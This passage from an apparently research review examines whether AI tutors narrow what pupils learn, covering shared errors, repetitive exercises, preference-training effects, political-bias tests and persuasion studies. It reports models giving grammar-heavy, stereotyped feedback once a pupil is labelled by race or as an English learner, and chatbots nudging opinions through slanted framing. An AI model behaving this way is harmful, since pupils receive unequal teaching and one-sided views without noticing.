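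These forecasters are also very different from pupils. Their average squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161, so they had good reason to ignore a chatbot, whereas a pupil usually knows less than the tutor. Metaculus reports a median, which barely moves if a minority of forecasters copy a model, but in a school every pupil who copies a mistake matters. The result is therefore weak evidence that pupils resist a tutor's errors.

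Spiro also compared the errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, people's errors across five topics closely resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics the change could easily be noise. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing and may now reinforce them. If so, a pupil who makes the same mistake as a tutor didn't necessarily get it from the tutor.

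### Trainee doctors and the missing classroom experiment

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In this study at a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. They attended a workshop on ten cases, with or without an AI system's annotations, and then judged 30 new scans. Among those who judged the new scans without AI, trainees who had seen the annotations in the workshop got 71.0% right, and the others got 67.8%.

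He and colleagues also counted shared errors. When someone from the annotated workshop misread a scan, about 41 of the 83 others in the group had misread it too. In the group that never had AI, the number was 47. Much of that difference arose because the annotated group made fewer errors overall. If errors had fallen on scans at random, the figures would have been about 24 and 27, so both groups shared errors about 1.7 or 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. Three-person majority votes were right more often after the annotated workshop (73.3% against 70.5%), but they fell slightly further short of the accuracy they would have reached if members' errors had been independent.

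In a second experiment with 240 trainees, one group had the AI's help on the first 15 scans and worked alone on the next 15. Working alone, these trainees got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had AI, and the group's votes came closer to what independent errors would allow. While they had the AI, they rejected 76% of its wrong diagnoses and only 14% of its correct ones. The learners in the statistics lesson were far worse at catching errors, perhaps because the trainees always had the scan in front of them and had to make their own diagnosis. However, the AI classified images and did not converse, and the tests came right after the training.

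No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with language-model tutors in a school. In such an experiment, some classes would share one tutor, others would use several tutors that made different errors, and others would keep their usual teacher and textbook. Several weeks later, all the pupils would take an unannounced, unaided test that included the facts the tutors had got wrong. The main measure would be how often two classmates gave the same wrong answer.

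The classes without AI are essential because students share mistakes anyway. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 exam questions, which students answered correctly 60.5% of the time on average, and checks whether models that err choose the wrong option students choose most often. Where they do, a wrong answer shared by a tutor and its students could come from the tutor or from the students themselves.

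If 10% of pupils would give a particular wrong answer without AI and 20% with the shared tutor, about 200 pupils in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. Assigning whole classes to each group would require more of them, because classmates influence one another, but it would let researchers measure how often pupils correct one another.

Schools would be right to refuse weeks of deliberately false lessons, but researchers could study the errors a tutor makes on its own. A tutor may explain something correctly to one pupil and falsely to another who asked the same question, and researchers could use conversation logs to identify who got which explanation. Delayed tests are already practical, since Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues used one in a trial of AI help with maths practice (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*). Researchers would also have to record which wrong answer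 each pupil gave, because they cannot tell from scores alone whether classmates made the same mistake.

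## Whether AI tutors narrow the ways students are taught

A tutor that never makes a mistake can still give every pupil the same kind of work. In a lesson on dividing by fractions, pupils might calculate 3 ÷ 1/4, draw how many quarters fit into three wholes, or explain why a classmate who answered 3/4 is wrong. These tasks differ in instructional form, meaning the kind of work a task or comment requires of a pupil. The form matters because a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger could do fifty more calculations without having to ask why this method fails.

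### Problems and comments by people and by models

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching material written by people with material written by six models. The human mathematics problems were 1,477 end-of-lesson exercises from Illustrative Mathematics, an American curriculum, and ranged from sixth grade to second-year high school algebra. The human writing feedback was 3,021 comments by 61 experienced English teachers on 448 school essays. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They received a description of the same curriculum unit, or the same essay, and wrote their own problems or comments. The researchers then removed anything unclear, unsolvable, inaccurate or off-topic, because flawed material can also look varied.

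The comparison of instructional forms used nine types of mathematics problem. Pupils might have to recall a fact, interpret what a number means, compute an answer, construct a graph or equation, create an example of their own, classify objects, connect two representations, evaluate a claim or analyse someone's reasoning. For example, solving 3x + 5 = 20 is computing an answer, and deciding whether 2b + b equals 3b for every b is evaluating a claim.

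Comments on essays fell into five types. "Operate" comments call for mechanical fixes that need no judgment, such as correcting spelling. "Elaborate" comments ask for more of what is already there, and the other three types ask the writer to connect ideas, interpret their significance or evaluate whether something works. A separate set of labels recorded how the teacher or model phrased each comment, for example as a correction, a command or an open question. Claude Sonnet 5 applied all the labels, and in a final check its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of the mathematics problems and more than 90% of the comments.

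| | By people | By models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems that ask pupils to compute | 49% | 81% |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comments that ask for more detail | 18% | 28% |
| Comments that supply the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Comments that give a command | 47% | 73% |

The models used the most common types of human-written problem even more often than people did, and almost never used the rare ones. Computing and constructing together made up about 96% of the models' problems. Less than 1% asked pupils to analyse reasoning, for example by finding the flaw in someone's argument. In a statistics unit, the curriculum asked pupils to invent five numbers with a mean of 10 and a median of 12. For the same unit, one of the smaller models, even after further training on human-written problems, mostly gave pupils lists of park visitors or of books read over the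 summer and asked them to draw a histogram or work out averages.

The study's design probably exaggerates the gap in one way. The curriculum's authors wrote for particular lessons and could see what they had already set, whereas each model wrote one problem at a time from the same summary of the whole unit. Other choices have the opposite effect. The researchers left out human problems that depended on pictures or tables, which often ask pupils to interpret or connect. They also describe Illustrative Mathematics as a high-quality curriculum, so the 49% may be lower than in an ordinary textbook or a hurried teacher's worksheet.

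Teachers' comments were more varied but also less reliable. Three small language models rated nearly all of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's comments as accurate, and 88.6% of the teachers'. Some of the rejected teacher comments were unusable, such as "same comment as earlier," but the models also marked down friendly remarks and very short corrections that a pupil would have understood.

No pupils took part, so the study can't show how much a narrower mix of tasks harms learning. Pupils need to practise computing, and a pupil who has just learned a method may need little else for a while. The result also matters less when a pupil uses a chatbot for homework set by a teacher, because the teacher has already chosen the form of the exercise.

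### Measuring sameness in words and meaning

Tan and colleagues also used two standard measures of how similar the texts in a set are. Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others and scores how many single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences they share. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and 0 means they have no words in common. Self-BLEU can miss similarities, because a model can replace apples with oranges and leave the exercise otherwise unchanged.

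The second measure, embedding similarity, tries to capture meaning. A separate program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers masked names and numbers, replacing each with a label for its type, so that differences in them would not count as variety. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x" and "Solve 4y + 7 = 31 for y" then become the same text. In essay comments, they masked quotations from the essay and any replacement wording. The table gives masked scores for the mathematics problems, and lower scores mean more variety.

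| | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, asked for varied answers | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked for varied answers | 0.62 | 0.48 |

By these scores, Gemini's problems were almost exactly as varied as the curriculum's when it was prompted for variety. But across the models, such prompts only reduced the share of computing problems from 81% to 64%, and problems that required pupils to analyse, connect or create remained about as rare as before. A company that tested its tutor with standard diversity scores could therefore conclude that it had fixed the lack of variety while pupils were still computing most of the time.

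### Why preference training favours the typical answer

Models may be copying the most common exercises in their training text, but copying alone would make those exercises only as common as they are in human writing. Something must also make models overuse them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this overuse to the people who rate models' answers, because people tend to like text that sounds familiar.

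Developers use such ratings to train a model to produce answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving too far from the probabilities it had before, which stops it from chasing high scores with strange text. Write p(y) for the original probability of an answer y, and u(y) for how good the answer really is. If raters also reward typical text, with strength α, the score is

$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log p(y)$$

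Let β be the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that give the best trade-off between score and penalty are proportional to the original ones multiplied by an exponential of the score:

$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the score into this formula turns the raters' preference for typical text into an extra power of p:

$$q(y)\propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

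If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all and cancels out. Training then raises each original probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to one. Any positive α has this effect, even if training works perfectly.

Suppose a model originally sets three equally good types of task 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. When α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum of 0.38 gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. With a power of 4, the shares would be 87%, 11% and 2%, so the third type would nearly vanish even if no rater thought it was worse.

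That example treats each type of task as a single answer, but training acts on whole texts, which can make the narrowing worse. Suppose computing and explaining each start at 50%, with computing split evenly among ten stock problems (5% each) and explaining among 100 different problems (0.5% each). Squaring the probability of each problem raises computing's share to 91%, because its wording is more standard. Explanations of mistakes probably come in more wordings than "solve for x," since each needs a character, a mistake and some reasoning.

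Zhang and colleagues checked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model was used to measure typicality. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show which power applies to a particular tutor, because that also depends on β, which companies seldom publish. Teachers might also rate exercises differently from the general raters in this data.

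Evidence from other work partly fits the theory. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes Liu's findings that variety survives when developers train a model to imitate sample answers and falls when they train it on preferences. But it reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A tutor could pick up a habit in the same way from a batch of similar sample lessons, even if raters never favored it.

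### Asking the model for variety

If preference training hides variety without erasing it, a different request may bring it back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking a model for several answers at once, each with its estimated probability. When they asked a model to name an American state, it kept answering California or Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a range of states with probabilities, its answers came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level.

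Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, but the probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse. A pupil who asks for one exercise at a time gets the most typical one each time, but a tutoring product could ask for twenty in the background and choose among them.

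Tan and colleagues tried verbalized sampling and a second prompt that asked for twenty responses representing "diverse instructional values." These prompts brought computing down to 64%, closing about half of the gap with the curriculum. They changed the essay comments less, cutting mechanical fixes by only 9%. Even when prompted for varied responses, Gemini corrected the spelling of "separate" in five of nine sample comments on an essay about censorship, while a teacher had told the writer that one line undercut the argument before it. The researchers chose these examples from the assignments with the largest gaps, so the contrast is larger than usual.

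Further training on human material did little better. The researchers trained two small models on half of the curriculum units and assignments and tested them on the rest. Computing and constructing still made up 96% of the acceptable mathematics problems. For essays, the models did learn to ask questions by imitating teachers' comments. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the models' comments, compared with 27% of the teachers'. But many of the questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and about a quarter of the models' comments failed the check for accuracy or relevance.

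The experiment leaves out a more obvious test, which is to name the types of problem wanted in the prompt. Neither prompt did this, so the experiment measures which types models produce by default. A teacher who asks for "a wrong solution to 52 − 38 for pupils to correct" has already chosen an analysing task. Nguyen and Singla (2025), in *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation*, worry that pupils will meet repetitive problems. They borrow a two-stage method from creativity research that first widens the range of ideas and then narrows it to a usable problem.

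### Whether other models offer something different

Switching tutors may not help, because different companies' models may tend to set the same exercises. Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, had reason to suspect this in 2024. KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* reports that students scattered around the United States gave him exam answers with the same phrases and even the same commas. He mentioned this to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who set out to test whether language models were the cause.

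In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

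Answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, are a poor baseline for these figures because any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

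Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the models' answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, however, so without human answers to the same request, the result doesn't show whether the models are narrower than people or faithfully repeat them. *Unraveling Creativity Through Variability* (Braccini, Aguzzi and Baldini, 2026) compared answers by people and models in an early-childhood setting. The models varied less, especially when they got the same question repeatedly, though the gap narrowed across different questions. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports the same pattern for tasks such as finding new uses for common objects.

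A class whose pupils use different brands will therefore see somewhat more variety than a class with one tutor, but probably less than the number of brands suggests. The mathematics study is consistent with this, since each of the six models produced less varied problems than the curriculum, but it didn't measure how much the models' problems differed from one another.

### Choices people keep and choices they hand over

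Similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar work by the people who use them, but programs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, became more alike in one respect after ChatGPT came out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) covers 61,565 programs published for Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. These programs often need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, for their random choices. Programmers have long liked 42, a number made famous by a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

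To see whether the convergence went deeper, Burtch measured how similar entries to the same contest were, both in their literal code and in embeddings meant to capture the code's purpose. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code became more alike, above all in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing graphs. The overall approach showed no significant convergence. An influx of beginners doesn't explain this pattern, because it also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed.

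The evidence on approach is more mixed than the headline result. The margin of error for the average distance between programs is wide enough that approaches could have converged as much as wording did. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which the programs vary, is more reassuring because it fell for wording but not for approach. But contests with more AI-written code comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, a link about half as strong as the one for wording.

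Burtch attributes this to people making some decisions themselves and leaving others to the assistant. A contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the seed, so the algorithms stay varied while the seeds converge. Contestants also have an incentive to think for themselves, because an entry that resembles everyone else's rarely wins.

This explanation is more reassuring for some uses of AI tutors than for others. A pupil who asks why flipping and multiplying works has chosen what kind of help to get, but one who types "give me ten questions on fractions" leaves the choice of task to the model, and will mostly get the type of question it produces by default. Pupils are also less able than contestants to notice what is missing, since someone who has never had to criticise a proof is unlikely to ask for that kind of exercise. Study modes and dedicated tutors that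 plan the whole session make even more of these choices for the pupil.

### Variety for one pupil and variety across pupils

A pupil with one human teacher may also see a narrow range of tasks. Another teacher may prefer discussion to drill, but that only helps the pupils in that teacher's class. Comparing a shared AI tutor with all human teachers at once therefore confuses how varied one pupil's work is with how much work differs between pupils.

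Suppose $p_{jk}$ is the share of pupil j's tasks that are of type k, and $\bar p_k$ is the average of that share over all n pupils. If someone draws two tasks at random from one pupil's work, the average chance that they are of different types is

$$W=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}p_{jk}^2$$

For two tasks drawn from everyone's work combined, the chance is

$$T=1-\sum_{k}\bar p_k^{\,2}$$

The difference, T − W, measures the variety between pupils. Ecologists similarly distinguish the variety of species in each wood from the variety across a region. Schaeffer and colleagues use this distinction to separate the range within each model from the differences between models.

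In this example, two pupils do two types of task, computing and explaining. One pupil's teacher sets 80% computing tasks, and the other's sets 20%. The table compares these teachers with a shared tutor that gives both pupils the same mix.

| | Within one pupil's work (W) | Between pupils (T − W) | All work combined (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teachers, with 80% and 20% computing | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
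| Shared tutor with 80% computing | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Shared tutor with 50% computing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The balanced tutor gives both pupils the same education, which is wider than the one either teacher gave. The tutor with 80% computing gives each pupil as much variety as before, but no one in the class now gets much practice at explaining, so nobody can pass that skill on. The combined figure is the same for the two teachers and the balanced tutor, so a study that reported only that figure would not show the difference between them.

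The essay comments in the study by Tan and colleagues came from 61 teachers, or about 50 comments each. Pooling them inflates the human advantage on Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, because the pooled comments also reflect differences between teachers. A single teacher who writes "awkward wording" on every third essay may score much like a model. Pooling distorts the 48% figure for mechanical fixes less, because that figure is an average. Some of the teachers may have asked for little else, but the teachers' comments were on average much less mechanical than the models'. Scoring each teacher separately would show how many are as repetitive as a model, and about 50 comments each should be enough to do this.

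The mathematics problems don't have this weakness, because they all come from one curriculum, Illustrative Mathematics. Every pupil whose school follows it from start to finish meets the full range. The problems are varied even though these pupils all share them, which counts against the idea that sharing by itself narrows teaching. The curriculum's writers planned a mixture of tasks, while the models wrote one problem after another with no overall plan. A tutor that draws its exercises from such a curriculum could keep the range, though a million pupils would still get the mixture its writers thought was good.

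### Feedback that changes with the pupil's description

Companies often promise variety between pupils through personalisation. In *EDUMATH*, for instance, Christ, Molitz and colleagues had models write word problems to match pupils' interests as well as the mathematics standards. A football fan and a rider can then get different stories, but if both have to compute a percentage, the form of instruction is the same. In theory, personalisation can also preserve deeper differences. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) use a mathematical model to show that writers who all adapt to one shared system can drift towards a single style, while systems that learn from each writer can keep their styles distinct. The model covers only style, and no one has tested it on real writers.

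AI tutors can also do harm in how they use information about a pupil. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They then repeated the request with one added sentence describing the writer as, for example, Black, female, unmotivated or an English learner. Because the essays stayed the same, any systematic change in the comments came from the description.

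To measure the changes, the researchers found the 20 words that most clearly set each group's comments apart and counted how often they appeared. For English learners, these words included "spelling," "verb," "tense" and "apostrophe," and the 20 words' share of the comments rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Words such as "evidence," "argument" and "counterargument" became rarer. The models commented more on grammar and less on the argument, even though the essay's grammar had not changed.

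The feedback also changed with the student's described race, gender and motivation. Students described as Black got more praise, including the word "powerful," and suggestions to write about their experience or about leadership. Comments to students described as White focused more on evidence and structure. The tutor told girls that it loved their confidence and boys that they needed another example. Students described as unmotivated got cheerful encouragement, while motivated ones got precise criticism.

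Some of this resembles good teaching. A pupil who has nearly given up may need encouragement before criticism, and an English learner may want help with verb tenses. But a good teacher would check the essay to see whether the tenses were wrong. Human teachers have these biases too. Earlier research found that they praise minority students too much and hold back useful criticism. However, a label in a school's records could lead every product that reads it to treat a student the same way, and switching products may not help, since all four models showed similar patterns.

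The models in this study, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are at least about two years old, and the researchers counted words but did not test what students learned. When they gave the models only a name that suggested a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Most of the problem may therefore depend on what schools and products tell the model about a pupil.

Such feedback would score well on a measure of variety between pupils, since an English learner and a classmate get different comments even when they hand in the same essay. But the English learner gets a narrower education, because even more of the comments are mechanical fixes, which already dominate models' feedback, and fewer address whether the argument works.

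## Whether tutors give everyone the same view of disputed questions

A tutor that discusses an essay's argument may still offer every pupil the same argument. AI tutors can make pupils' views of a disputed question uniform by reaching the same verdict, by choosing the same facts and options to present, or by declining to take sides. Discussions of "AI bias" often don't distinguish between these, but a test that detects one can miss the others.

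### Verdicts, selections and refusals

The table shows how each kind of uniformity might look in answers to a history question and an ethics question.

| | Was the bombing of Hiroshima justified? | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Every tutor concludes that it was, because it ended the war | Every tutor concludes that it is, because animals suffer |
| Same selection | Every tutor weighs the cost of an invasion against civilian deaths and leaves out the Soviet declaration of war | Every tutor covers suffering and climate and leaves out religious duties and herders' livelihoods |
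| Same refusal | Every tutor lists the views of historians and won't compare them | Every tutor calls it a personal choice and stops there |

Pupils can disagree with a verdict they see, but an omission is much harder to spot. Someone who has never heard that the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima won't notice when a tutor leaves it out. Refusing to give a verdict can also take a side, even though it looks neutral. Saying that eating meat is "a personal choice" contradicts anyone who thinks it is wrong. And if every tutor only lists views, pupils never see how someone gets from them to a conclusion.

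Chatbots now mostly refuse to take sides in party politics. They generally avoided recommending a party before Spain's general election, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). But refusals can hide large differences between models. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Elon Musk's Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

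### Which questions to teach as open

A tutor teaches badly by presenting the shape of the Earth as a matter of opinion, or the merits of a tax policy as fact. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the British philosopher Michael Hand built on earlier work by Robert Dearden to propose an epistemic criterion for telling such questions apart. Under this criterion, teachers should present a question as open when people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason, and as settled when the evidence and arguments clearly favour one answer.

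Hand starts from the idea that education should help pupils believe things for good reasons. When the reasons clearly favour one answer, a teacher who calls the question open misleads the class about the evidence. Steering the class towards an answer that the reasons don't clearly favour means relying on something other than reasons. He rejects the simpler rule that a question is open whenever people disagree about it, because a determined minority could then open any question it liked. He also applies his criterion to morality. He argues that the usual arguments against homosexuality fail and that schools should therefore teach that it is not wrong, however many parents disagree.

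The criterion has critics because, as that example shows, someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and people whose views are ruled out will say that the judge assumed the answer. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy give more weight to whether a policy question is being debated in elections, courts and legislatures, since pupils will soon have to decide such questions with people who disagree. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) want a middle option, in which a teacher argues for a conclusion but leaves pupils free to reject it. Hand's critics have a point, but their own tests also need a judge. A question can be open in one country's parliament and settled in another's, and an open question can be settled within a few years.

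A provider decides which questions its model treats as settled for every pupil who uses it, usually without publishing a list. The model's treatment of a question may also depend on the country involved. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involved different countries. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. In such cases, a pupil who asked about two equivalent annexations would get an analysis of one but be told that the question about the other rested on a false premise.

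### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

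OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies concern recipes, code or homework, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one reply in a hundred is about politics, and up to 10% if one in a thousand is.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same work from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and another for a Republican one. A model gets a low score if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also counts refusals and answers that acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers.

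In both tests, the company chose the questions, defined what counted as a fault and used its own model as grader, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each graded some of their own answers. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models' high agreement is only limited evidence that the grading was fair, because they could share a slant. Some of their disagreements came from the definition of balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on how one views refusals.

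Anthropic has kept publishing scores. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and names three outside organisations that are reviewing how the company's models handle political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

### What outsiders find

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. He read the answers and recorded whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results by model. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

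| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

Grok and Claude look almost as balanced as Gemini in one column and far less balanced in the other, partly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic checks whether a model helps both sides equally when users say which side they want. Schaul's questions leave the choice of side to the model, which is closer to what happens when a pupil types in an essay title. A tutor could therefore get a perfect score on Anthropic's test and still give the same one-sided answer to every pupil who asks an open question.

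The 30-word limit in the Post's test makes the models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use, since a longer answer has room for a second side. Anthropic made this objection, and OpenAI could not replicate the findings. A high score for balance isn't always a good sign. Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources, and a teacher who follows Hand might well regard that question as settled.

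The pattern is less partisan when models write longer texts. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it) and averaged the scores for each model and proposal. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another. But Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, which come from three countries, took similar positions across the proposals. GPT wrote neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender. For example, it averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83.

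This is a mixed result for a school that wants variety. Four of the six brands would give pupils much the same emphasis, and most of the remaining variety comes from one company with a strong outlook of its own. Pupils can also ask for the other side, since every model argued against a proposal at least 97% of the time when told to. However, another model did the scoring, and the researchers hadn't finished checking it against human judgment.

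Tests that place models on a left–right map deserve less trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight open-weight models in 300 set-ups. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions varied considerably with the language, instructions and answer format.

### Answers narrower than people's preferences

Pupils disagree about more than party politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used everyday requests such as "I'm struggling with a loss," where one person may want an answer that mentions faith and another a secular one. People chose between prepared answers that differed on two scales from research on world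 values. One scale runs from traditional and religious to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. The models wrote their own answers, which GPT-4o placed on the same scales.

People in every country were spread across both scales, which run from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular and oriented towards self-expression. The headline figure of a 41% match with human preferences means that 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more security-minded than any model's average.

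Some of the human spread is probably noise. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and about 70% of those concerned these two scales, or about seven per scale if they divided evenly. If people chose at random among the secular, balanced and traditional answers (scored 1, 0.5 and 0), their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even people with no real preference would appear to differ. Noise can't explain why every model ended up in the same corner. The models' skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional answers.

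The models can write the missing answers. When the researchers drew four separate answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request raised that to 60%. As with exercises, training on people's ratings may hide less typical answers, so two classmates who each ask once will probably get answers with the same values.

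### Whether framing changes minds

The experiment closest to a history lesson suggests that shared framing can affect pupils' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read summaries of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and a 1968 student protest movement, some from GPT-4o and others from Wikipedia. GPT-4o's summaries influenced readers' opinions even when they were accurate and nobody had told the model to persuade. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but adds that they could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts.

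Writing with a slanted assistant has a clearer effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, described in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardized testing while an assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. Their own attitudes then moved towards that side by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggestions. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable, and warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference. In an earlier experiment with more than 1,500 people, described in Waldron's (2023) *Writing with AI help can shift your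 opinions*, those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it.

Conversations with chatbots can also change people's political views. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in a study of voters published in *Nature* in 2025. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, mostly to find out what makes chatbots persuasive. Training and instructions aimed at persuasion had a larger effect than personalisation or model size, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

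These chatbots and writing assistants were set up to argue one side, which an ordinary tutor isn't. Participants also used them for only a few minutes, and most were adults with settled views. A fourteen-year-old writing about the death penalty for the first time may not have a view yet. No experiment has yet followed pupils through a year of lessons with a tutor that leans slightly one way.

### A textbook reform in China

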